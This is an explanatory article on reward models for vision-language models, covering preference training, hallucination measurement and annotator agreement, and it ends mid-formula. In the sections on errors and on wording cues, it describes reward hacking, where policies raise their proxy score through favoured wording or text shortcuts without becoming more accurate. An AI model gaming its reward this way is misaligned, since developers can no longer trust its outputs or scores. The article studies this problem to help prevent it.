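# Reward models for vision-language models: how preferences about images differ from preferences about text

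## What a reward model does when the question includes an image

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers of another AI system. People cannot rate every answer produced in training, so developers use these scores to train the system to give better answers, or to choose among several answers it has already written. The method developed mainly around text chatbots. Many systems now also accept photographs, charts and screenshots, and when a question includes an image, a good answer has to be accurate about the image as well as clear and helpful.

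### How a language model takes in an image

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images (sometimes video) as input and answers in text. It usually has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, often a small neural network, converts each list into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, works this way. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), its patch vectors sit in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

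Most developers train the encoder and the language model together. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, instead left GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, unchanged and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between it and an existing image encoder. Their results give a rough sense of how much the images contribute. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, the combined system got 56.8% right with the images and 42.3% without them, where random guessing would get 12.2%. On the related benchmark MMMU, the images raised accuracy on accounting questions from 36.7% to 56.7% but did not help on art questions. A jointly trained model may well gain more from images, but it also starts from a language model that can answer many questions about images without seeing them.

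### From a pair of answers to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same image and question, which a person or another AI system has labelled as better (chosen) and worse (rejected). In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer statements that the image did not support, and to choose the more helpful answer only if the two tied.

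To get from such pairs to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then minimises this loss over the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(image, question, chosen) − r(image, question, rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the annotator's label. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would drop to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. The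 gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability, so it is more than twice as large for the wrongly ordered pair as for the correctly ordered one.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the input. When the input includes an image, that amount can vary from image to image, so a score of 1.2 for an answer about one photograph and 0.4 for an answer about another do not establish which answer is better. The image is available to the reward model when it scores each answer, but the formula has no term for how much the model uses it.

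Reward models come in two main designs. A discriminative reward model is a vision-language model whose text output has been replaced with a layer that gives a single score. A generative reward model, also called a judge, writes its verdict as text, often after a critique or some reasoning. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, describe a recent shift in the field towards generative designs. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, say one reason for their appeal is that a written critique, unlike a score alone, at least offers a rationale that a person can check.

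### Three uses of a reward

Reinforcement learning makes the most direct use of the score. The model in training, known as the policy, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty exists because a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, as Rafailov and colleagues explain. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

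For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Sun and colleagues used for their vision-language model. PPO needs a second network, the value model, to predict the reward so that the policy can learn from answers that score higher than expected. The value model is often about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems in text, doesn't need a value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's advantage. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so the first answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.6, the middle two get −0.2 each, and the last gets −1.1. Training then makes the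 first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others for the same prompt, so runs often sample many answers per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. If every answer about an image mentions the same non-existent dog and loses the same amount of reward for it, subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. The policy then gets no signal about the dog until some answer leaves it out.

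Not every training run uses the drift penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it when training with a rule-based verifier, which automatically checks answers against known facts, instead of a learned reward model. The penalty may also have less effect than its place in the formula suggests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that it acted much like stopping training early in their text-only experiments, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

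A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the reward model only to select answers. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. This is still optimisation, and Gao and colleagues give the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the KL divergence between the selected output and the policy's ordinary output. The divergence is about 1.8 at N = 16 and about 5.9 at N = 1,000, so roughly sixty times as many samples produce about three times the divergence.

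In the remaining use, the reward model labels pairs and then drops out. The policy, or some other model, writes two answers to each question; the reward model marks the higher-scoring one as chosen; and the policy trains on the resulting pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues devised DPO for pairs that people had labelled, but the algorithm is indifferent to where the labels come from. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and replaces the score r with a quantity that the policy itself supplies:

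β × log( policy's probability of the answer ÷ starting model's probability of the answer )

With β at 0.1, suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 3 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 5. The difference is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the loss is 0.37, as in the worked pair above. No separate reward model runs during this training. For a vision-language model, the image is part of the input on which both probabilities depend. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup. If the reward model mislabelled a pair beforehand because it misread the image, that pair has the same weight in training the policy as a correct one.

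### Errors in the answer and errors in the score

In this setting, a hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image does not support. Text-only models hallucinate too, but Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* that an answer about an image has to be faithful to that image as well as to general knowledge. For example, "bananas are yellow" is fine as general knowledge but false of a photograph of green ones.

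Yu and colleagues asked people to correct the false passages in a vision-language model's answers to about 1,400 prompts, then sorted the corrections by type. Several examples below come from *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

| Type | Example | Share of corrections in Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Inflammation in a normal medical scan | 41.2% |
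| Position | A cup "on the table" that is not on the table | 20.3% |
| Number | Two cars where there is one | 16.5% |
| Attribute | A red dress that is blue | 10.0% |
| Action | A man riding a bicycle that he is pushing | 5.3% |
| Other | | 6.8% |

The shares describe one model from 2023, and the boundaries between types are partly a matter of convention. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, for instance, counts calling a cat a dog as an attribute error. Vázquez and colleagues give misread text its own category, which makes sense now that people ask models about receipts and screenshots. They also ran a competition in which 27 teams built systems to mark the hallucinated passages in answers. Spotting false statements about an image is itself a hard visual task, and the best systems reached an average overlap of 0.51 with the passages that human annotators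 had marked, where 1 is a perfect match.

A reward model has to perform some version of that task, and it can fail. A visual misjudgement is an error by the reward model about what the image shows, which leads it to prefer the wrong answer. It is distinct from a hallucination, which is in the policy's text, and either can occur without the other. The combination is the damaging case, because training then pushes the policy towards the false statement. In their first experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. They blamed the poor image understanding of the model from which they had initialised it.

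One way to measure hallucination without a learned judge is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It relies on COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms such as "player" to "person", and checks each one against the labels and against captions that people wrote for the same photograph. The metric has two forms:

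CHAIR per object = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per sentence = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

A lower score is better. The original version of the metric covers 80 kinds of object and ignores colours, positions and actions. A caption that mentions almost nothing scores very well.

Reward hacking means that the policy gains reward without improving at the intended task, or while getting worse at it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the gap between the true objective, which the developer cannot compute, and the proxy reward computed in its place. With images, for example, the policy may guess an answer from the wording of the question. If the guess is right, a reward that checks only the final answer gives it the same score as an answer based on the image.

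Gao and colleagues measured the general pattern in text. They used a large reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. With both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, the large model's score rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept improving.

Image captioning had shown something similar before anyone trained reward models for chatbots with vision. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning models before and after reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a score for similarity to human-written captions. In the TopDown model, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Two other models with attention, a mechanism for focusing on regions of the image, also hallucinated more after this training. Of the two models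 without attention, one hallucinated at about the same rate by this measure and the other slightly less.

The same study illustrates the difficulty with two captions for a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," although there is no bench. Another wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The first caption mentions three objects, one of them absent, so its per-object CHAIR is 0.33, compared with 0 for the second. The first caption still scored higher on CIDEr, at 0.87 compared with 0.54.

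A reader who saw only the two captions would have no reason to choose the shorter one. Both are grammatical and plausible, and the first contains everything in the second plus a detail. If the same captions were paired with a photograph of the woman sitting on a bench, the label should flip. An image-grounded preference is one whose correct label depends on what the image shows and can't be determined from the text alone.

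## Formal analysis: what the training pairs allow a reward model to learn

The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whatever the reason for the difference. A reward model can therefore fit a set of pairs by learning to prefer answers that match the image, or by learning some other feature that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

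Yu and colleagues split the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

Y = Yp + Ys + Yn

Yp is the behaviour people truly prefer, such as being accurate and helpful. Ys is shallow bias, the features that correlate with the label in the dataset but have nothing to do with why anyone preferred the answer. Yn is linguistic noise, the many ways of saying the same thing.

For a photograph of two brown horses by a red fence, the chosen answer might be "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence" and the rejected one "This charming scene shows two brown horses near a blue fence." The colour of the fence belongs to Yp, and the choice between "beside" and "near" belongs to Yn. If flowery openings appear mostly in rejected answers across the dataset, "This charming scene" belongs to Ys.

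Noise slows learning because the model needs more pairs to average it out, but it doesn't shift the scores in any particular direction. Bias does shift them, and a reward model that fits the bias is vulnerable to reward hacking. Nobody can compute the three parts for a real pair, since the label records only which answer won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how Bradley-Terry models rely on statistical patterns across similar examples because the label doesn't show which quality decided the preference.

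An image makes Yp harder to learn without making Ys any harder. The shallow bias is in the words of the answers, which a language model processes well. To check the colour of the fence, the model has to find the fence among the image patches, identify its colour and compare that with a word in the answer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Devil Is in the Details* that models learn easier features first, and that visual features are harder to learn because an image contains much more fine detail than a sentence.

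Yu and colleagues had people correct only the false passages, so that the two answers in a pair share the rest of their wording. They hoped this would remove both the bias and the noise. Some cue in the text seems to remain, because a reward model that Li, Wen and colleagues trained on those pairs without the images still ordered 85.5% of held-out pairs correctly.

### A wording cue that is right 85% of the time

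A toy case shows what a cue of that strength does to training. Suppose that some feature of the wording points to the chosen answer in 85% of pairs, and that a scorer uses only this feature. It gives the answer with the cue a lead of m over the other answer. Its average loss is

0.85 × [−log σ(m)] + 0.15 × [−log σ(−m)]

The slope of this expression is σ(m) − 0.85, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.85. That gives m = log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. The average loss at that point is 0.42, compared with 0.69 for a scorer that gives every answer the same score.

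A pair's weight in training is one minus the probability that the scorer assigns to its label. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same weight for text reward models. At the start every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the scorer has learned the cue, the 85% of pairs that it orders correctly have a weight of 0.15, and the other 15% have a weight of 0.85. The average weight falls to about 0.26, and half of that comes from the 15% of pairs where the cue fails. Training still pushes the scorer to read the image somewhat, but much of that push comes from this small minority of pairs. In a real dataset some of them will be labelling mistakes, which train the scorer to judge the image wrongly.

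*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect in neural networks more generally. In one demonstration, a small network was trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that they could be separated almost entirely by horizontal position, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation didn't change this. The paper also proves that strengthening one feature can reduce how much the trained network responds to another, even though both predict the label. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, two classes and two interacting features. Reward models use the same kind of loss, but the theorem doesn't establish the effect in large vision-language models.

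Policies can also learn to rely on text instead of the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), adding a caption to each training prompt let the policy find the answer in text. That policy earned almost the full accuracy reward, but in a later test with the image alone it improved by 0.120, compared with 0.323 for a policy trained without captions.

More training would not necessarily fix the toy scorer, because its scores also depend on how accurately it reads the image. Suppose it reads the relevant fact from the image correctly in 80% of pairs, and that its reading errors are unrelated to the wording cue. The loss-minimising score adds the two pieces of evidence, with a weight of log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for the cue and log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the image. When the two disagree, the cue outweighs the image by about 0.35, so the image affects the scorer's confidence but never changes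 which response scores higher. With a visual accuracy of 90%, the image would get a weight of 2.20 and outweigh the cue whenever they disagreed.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) similarly argues that vision-language models neglect images when they answer questions because the language prior, meaning what the model expects from text alone, predicts the answer better than the pixels do.

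On new pairs from the same dataset, the scorer with 80% visual accuracy still gets 85% right. On pairs where the wording cue carries no information, it gets 50%, the same as the scorer that can't use the image at all. A policy trained against the cue-only scorer can raise any answer's score by 1.73 by adopting the favoured wording, without making the answer more accurate.

### How the rejected answers define the reward

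The same calculation gives a more general result about what a reward model learns. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score web captions above altered versions and derived the ideal score for such training.

Fix an image and a question. Let p(y) be the probability that the source of chosen answers produces answer y, and q(y) the probability that the source of rejected answers produces it. Draw the two answers in each pair independently, and consider any two answers, a and b. Pairs with a chosen and b rejected turn up at a rate of p(a)q(b). Pairs with the roles reversed turn up at a rate of p(b)q(a). As in the toy case, the best lead for a over b is the log of the ratio of these rates:

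s(a) − s(b) = log[ p(a)q(b) ÷ p(b)q(a) ] = log[ p(a)/q(a) ] − log[ p(b)/q(b) ]

One score satisfies this for every pair of answers at once:

s(y) = log[ p(y)/q(y) ] + a constant

This density ratio measures how much more typical an answer is of the chosen source than of the rejected source. The full version also includes a temperature, which only rescales the scores. If a true caption is equally common in both sources, its log ratio is 0. If the developer then switches to a rejected source that almost never produces that caption, its score rises, even though the caption and the photograph are the same.

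The ratio reflects every difference between the sources. If people write the chosen captions and a model writes the rejected ones, the ideal score also rewards human style and length. Li, Fan and colleagues had this problem with a reward model trained on such pairs, which did worse than chance on a benchmark. The ratio also has no term for how serious an error is, so a caption with a small error can score below one with a gross error if the first kind of error is common among the rejected captions and the second is rare.

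### Topic match and factual accuracy

A cheap way to get a rejected caption is to borrow one from another image. The rejected source is then the whole collection of captions, and the ideal score becomes

s(y) = log[ probability of the caption given this image ÷ probability of the caption overall ] + a constant

This log ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the caption and the image. It measures how strongly the two are associated, not whether the caption is true.

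Li, Fan and colleagues show the difference with a simplified model in which each caption has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. Suppose that captions about horses make up 80% of the captions for one photograph but only 2% of the collection, and that 90% of captions on any topic are correct. The ratio of correct horse captions' share for the photograph to their share of the collection is (0.80 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90) = 40. For incorrect horse captions, it is (0.80 × 0.10) ÷ (0.02 × 0.10) = 40. The share of captions that are correct or incorrect cancels, so both kinds get a score of log 40, or about 3.69. A reward model that learned this score perfectly could distinguish a photograph of a horse from one of a kitchen, but it would give the same score to two horse captions that differed only in whether they called a fence red or blue.

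Another way to make the rejected caption is to change one fact in the original. In an example from Li, Fan and colleagues, the edit changes the fence next to a pair of horses from red to blue. The topic, style and length stay the same, so they can't explain the label. In the simplified model, each edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one or the reverse, and the original is always chosen. If 90% of the originals are correct, the label favours the correct version in 90% of pairs, and its ideal lead is log(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20. The formula is the same as for the wording cue, but the feature that predicts the label is now factual accuracy. It ranks the correct version higher as long as more than half of the originals are correct.

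The same principle applies to text. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer the true continuation of a web document to other continuations in the same training batch. One way of splitting the documents raised average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by up to 7.7 points, while another raised it by only 0.8. They attribute the gap to the first method's rejected continuations, which often came from nearby in the same document and so were harder to rule out by topic alone.

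When the two captions in a pair differ by one edited fact, a scorer can still do well from the text alone. Suppose that red fences are nine times as common as blue fences in the original captions, and a program swaps the two colours to make the rejected captions. The chosen caption then says "red" in 90% of these pairs, so a scorer can do well by always preferring "red", whatever the photograph shows. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by adding pairs that keep the answer fixed and change the image. It trains the policy to give the answer a higher implicit reward with the original image than with a version that has visual information removed. A scorer that ignores the image gives both sides the same score, so its loss on these pairs stays at 0.69.

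An ordinary reward model trained this way could still learn another shortcut, which is to score intact images above damaged ones without comparing either with the answer. A stricter design uses the same two answers with two images and reverses which answer is preferred, as in the example of the woman on the phone, where one image has a bench and the other doesn't. A preference for certain words can't get both pairs right, and a preference for certain images doesn't help because it adds the same amount to the scores of both answers about an image.

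### Where the assumptions fail

The density-ratio proof assumes that the reward model can assign any score to any answer. Li, Fan and colleagues built a far more limited model, a weighted sum of features from a frozen vision-language model, with just 2,048 weights in the smallest version. Its ideal weights follow the average difference between chosen and rejected features, with pairs it still gets wrong counting more. This result assumes an idealised training procedure, so their actual optimiser may not reach those weights.

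The proof also requires that any answer possible in one source be possible in the other. Their own mixture violates this requirement because it includes some captions from other images, which they treat as having zero probability for the current image. The ideal score for such a caption would be minus infinity, but in practice the simplicity of the scorer and a penalty on large weights keep the scores finite.

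Another assumption is that the two answers in a comparison are independent, but an edited caption depends on its original. Training compares every chosen caption in a batch of eight with every rejected one, each scored with its own image, so one comparison in eight is between a caption and its own edit. In a small example from the proof, these dependent comparisons reduce the ideal lead from log 16 (2.77) to log 11 (2.40). The answers keep the same order in that example, but the density ratio no longer gives their exact scores.

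Length is a more practical worry, because the ideal score is independent of length only if chosen and rejected answers with the same content have the same distribution of lengths. Changing a colour word meets this condition, but some of the other edits delete or replace whole passages, and the rejected captions are about 5% shorter on average. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore say that nothing makes their target independent of length. They also present the topic-and-accuracy model as an example of one distinction that edits can teach, and don't claim that edited captions are better training data in general.

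### The same problem with text alone

Reward models for text also rely too much on wording. Lu and colleagues distinguish the signal that depends on the prompt from artefacts of the answer alone, such as its length or an overly agreeable tone. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, similarly split the reward into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that also depends on the prompt. They argue that standard training widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers without accounting for the prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also starts from a text reward model that exploits surface cues, and notes that those cues do predict the chosen answer in the model's training data.

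Text and image judges differ in how easily they can check the evidence. If an article says that a meeting is on Thursday and a summary says Tuesday, a text judge receives both words as text. It may fail to compare them, but it doesn't have to work out from pixels which day the article gave. In terms of the toy case, its reading accuracy on such a simple fact should be close to 100%, well above the 85% accuracy of the wording cue, so the loss-minimising score follows the evidence. A judge of image answers may fall below 85% on counting or small print, even if it is well above that on naming a horse.

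The contrast is weaker when the prompt doesn't contain the relevant facts. A text judge needs outside knowledge to decide whether a treaty dates from 1648, and it has to do some mathematics to judge a proof.

### How objective is a preference about an image?

Preferences about images can fairly be called more objective than preferences about text for the part of the label that depends on visible facts. Two people who disagree about the colour of a fence or the number of horses can check the photograph.

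But the label usually covers more than that. *Learning What Matters* (2026) annotates about 321,000 vision-language preference pairs along 21 dimensions, and an overall preference has to combine such judgements into one choice. Suppose one answer describes the horses, the weather and the landscape in useful detail but gets the fence's colour wrong, while another says only "Two horses." The photograph shows which answer contains an error, but not how much detail makes up for one wrong colour or whether the person asking wanted a friendly tone. Sun and colleagues' rule for crowdworkers put accuracy first and used helpfulness only to break ties, so the developer decides such cases.

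A reward model can also learn the checkable part of a preference without learning the rest. The largest model that Li, Fan and colleagues trained on altered captions chose correctly in 81.0% of a benchmark's hallucination pairs but only 47.5% of its general-preference pairs, about the same as guessing. Reward models for generated images show a similar split. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tested existing models trained on human preferences and found none that was strong at both visual reasoning and predicting those preferences.

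## Human labelling studies: why people find these preferences hard to give

People find it hard to choose the better of two image descriptions because the descriptions often run to a paragraph and both may contain mistakes. The choice is easy when both answers are short and only one is wrong.

### Ranking two flawed descriptions

Suppose two answers describe a photograph of a kitchen. One counts four chairs where there are three and gets everything else right. The other counts the chairs correctly but adds a microwave that isn't there. To rank them, an annotator has to find both errors and then decide whether a wrong count is worse than an invented object. Two annotators can agree about what the photograph shows and still rank the answers differently.

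Yu and colleagues report that annotators usually can't agree on a ranking when each answer has its own strengths and flaws, and they blame this for poor label quality in earlier datasets. The answers they collected averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected passages, or about one correction every 24 words. An annotator ranking two such answers would have to weigh about five false passages in a single choice.

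A ranking also doesn't provide the correct answer. If both descriptions misread the clock on the kitchen wall, the model can't learn the correct time from the annotator's choice. The Bradley-Terry loss raises the score of the whole chosen answer, including its mistakes, so if an annotator prefers an answer that wrongly counts four chairs, training rewards the wrong count too. Over many pairs this should even out, because wrong counts ought to appear more often in rejected answers, but it takes a lot of labels.

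Long text answers have the same problem, but checking an answer against an image takes more work. An annotator can search an article for a disputed sentence, whereas they have to look over the whole photograph to be sure that there is no microwave in it.

### Correcting the answer instead

In RLHF-V (Yu et al., 2023), annotators corrected answers instead of ranking them. A vision-language model called Muffin answered about 1,400 prompts, which came partly from an existing training set and partly from GPT-4. Annotators changed only the false passages, and each corrected answer became the chosen one, with the original as the rejected one. An annotator can change "four chairs" to "three chairs" without judging how bad a wrong count is, and the correction also gives the model the right count.

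Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a token in a corrected passage counts no more than any other. Yu and colleagues replaced that sum with a weighted average:

log-probability of the answer = (1/N) × [ sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens ]

N = number of unchanged tokens + γ × number of corrected tokens

Both sums are of token log-probabilities, and γ was 5. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. If 8 of an answer's 80 tokens were in corrected passages, they would make up 10% of an unweighted average, but about 36% (40/112) of the average with γ at 5. Dividing by N is meant to keep an answer's length from affecting its score.

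To evaluate the models, people marked the hallucinations in each model's answers to 146 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination of each kind. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with answers written by people.

| Hallucination | Muffin | VQAv2 training only | Corrections, ordinary DPO | Corrections, weighted DPO |
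|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Position | 16.4 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Number | 26.0 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Any kind | 74.7 | 65.1 | 57.5 | 55.5 |

The headline 34.8% cut in hallucination is the relative fall for objects, from 33.6% to 21.9%. Hallucinations of any kind fell by about 26% in relative terms, and half of that fall came from the VQAv2 training. The benefit of the corrections is clearest for objects, since VQAv2 training alone did not reduce object hallucinations.

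The weighting formula added little. It beat ordinary DPO by two percentage points, or three answers out of 146, and did worse on numbers. One likely reason is that ordinary DPO already focuses on the corrections to some extent. The two answers in a pair are identical up to the first correction, so the tokens before it have the same probability in both and cancel out.

Each correction also seemed to be more useful for training than a ranking. A model trained on only 200 corrections hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 of the crowd comparisons that Sun and colleagues had collected. The two datasets differed in their questions and answers as well as in the type of label, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of correcting.

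Corrections remove false statements but do little to fix omissions. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest model in the comparison, mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as the corrected model. On a test graded by GPT-4, the corrected model scored higher than Muffin in conversation (93.1 versus 89.3) but lower in detailed description (75.3 versus 79.7).

When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They think this training taught the model to describe details it couldn't make out. A correction stays closer to the model's own level of detail, but it can still include a fact that the model can't make out, such as the time on a distant clock.

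These are results for 2023 models, when even GPT-4V hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers, and the rates say little about current systems.

### How often annotators agree

Better instructions can make judgements more consistent even when annotators still compare answers. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts through the data-labelling company Surge AI, at $250 an hour, to label *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark of reward models. For general questions and long captions, three annotators judged whether each of two answers was correct and which was better. Under the early instructions, all three agreed about correctness 61% of the time. After several pilot rounds and a rewrite of the instructions, this rose to 75%. The rate of non-disagreement about which answer was better rose from 63% to 75%.

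The main change in the new instructions was to ask annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. A major error could be a misreading of the image, a flaw in the reasoning or a factual mistake. An accurate answer such as "this is a photo of a person" now counted as inadequate if the prompt asked for a long caption. The instructions also told annotators to leave debatable points alone. In the pilot, some had questioned whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which couldn't be determined from the image.

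Unanimity among three people is a strict measure of agreement. If three people answer yes or no and don't all agree, exactly one of the three pairs still agrees. Unanimity rates of 61% and 75% therefore mean any two annotators agreed about 74% and 83% of the time.

Some of the gain probably came from practice over the pilot rounds, and some from an easier task, since annotators who ignore minor errors have less to find and weigh. Ignoring minor errors makes sense for a benchmark but is a drawback for training. If one answer gets a small detail wrong and the other doesn't, annotators following the instructions have little reason to prefer the accurate one.

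The evidence above doesn't show that images are harder to judge than text. The closest comparison is in *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which collected preferences for eight combinations of text, images, audio and video. Ten annotators compared the answers in 100 pairs sampled from each task. Agreement was 73.2% (± 2.1) for text answers to text prompts and 62.5% (± 7.3) for text answers to prompts with an image. Agreement on generated images was also lower than on text-only tasks, at 63.2%.

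The 11-point gap in agreement between text (73.2%) and images (62.5%) makes a real difference to a reward model. If these figures are the chance that two annotators agree, and each annotator independently gives the more common verdict with the same probability q, then the chance of agreement is q² + (1 − q)². That puts q at about 0.84 for text and 0.75 for images, so about one label in six would go against the more common verdict for text, compared with one in four for images. A reward model that always gave the more common verdict would match only 75% of the individual labels on image questions.

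The comparison is only rough, because the text prompts and the image prompts came from different datasets and mostly different models answered them. If the text answers differed more in quality, they would have been easier to rank whether or not images are hard to judge. With only 100 pairs per task, the image figure is also uncertain. A stricter test would keep the questions and answers the same and give some annotators the photograph and others a complete written description of it.

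Ji and colleagues also added language feedback, in which each answer gets a written critique and suggestions for improvement. Agreement rose to 70.5% on image questions and 74.1% on text, which narrowed the gap to 3.6 points. This suggests that much of the disagreement about images arises because annotators miss errors or weigh them differently, and that writing the errors down helps. But AI models wrote some of the feedback, so annotators who read it may have agreed partly because they followed the same advice.

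The project collected preference labels from both people and GPT-4o for the text and image tasks. In a separate check, Ji and colleagues found that AI and human preferences matched less well in multimodal cases than in text.

### Asking for scores and reasons

Annotators had much more to do in the largest campaign here, *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers selected about 30,000 questions from a pool of 10 million. Roughly 24,000 were ordinary questions about images, 4,200 were about videos and 2,000 concerned safety. The researchers grouped the images by similarity and sampled from each group. They didn't remove questions with near-identical wording, as a developer might with text, because the same question can need a completely different answer when the image changes.

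Strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the questions. Annotators scored each answer on three criteria and gave their reasons:

- helpfulness: whether the answer is relevant and does what the user wanted
- faithfulness: whether it describes the objects, their attributes and their relationships correctly
- ethical considerations: whether it is safe and fair and respects privacy

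They then ranked the answers overall and justified the ranking. This produced more than 120,000 comparison pairs, or about four per question.

Separate scores remove some of the ambiguity. An annotator can give the description with the invented microwave a low score for faithfulness and a high one for helpfulness. But the annotator still has to combine the two into an overall ranking, and standard Bradley-Terry training uses only that ranking. Zhang and colleagues say that current training methods make too little use of the separate scores and the reasons.

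More than 50 annotators labelled the dataset over two months, and eight experts in multimodal research checked their work and sent poor labels back. The 9,575 questions that called for a long answer about an image made up about a third of the dataset. They took more than eight minutes each on average, or nearly 1,300 hours in total. At the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts, those hours alone would cost over $300,000.

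Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost makes this kind of labelling hard to scale. They defend it by arguing that the differences between good answers were often too fine for the models available in early 2025 to judge.

### What users vote for

Votes from people already using the models cost much less. On the websites WildVision and Chatbot Arena, a user can upload an image, ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. WildVision's public dataset has about 10,400 of these comparisons. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) released 30,000 from about 14,000 Chatbot Arena users.

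The voter is the person who asked the question, which can be an advantage. Someone who uploads a photograph of their own garden, for example, knows whether it has a fence. But voters may be unable to tell which answer is right when they want a plant identified or a homework problem solved.

To check the votes, Chou and colleagues asked four PhD students to judge a sample of 516 comparisons. Leaving out ties, users agreed with these experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. The questions all included images, yet the experts' agreement rate was higher than the 73.2% that Ji and colleagues found for text. Differences between studies can apparently be about as large as the gap between text and images within one study, so we can't tell which is harder to judge by comparing agreement rates from separate studies.

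Chou and colleagues also estimated how much style affects the votes, by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that A beats B = σ( strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference )

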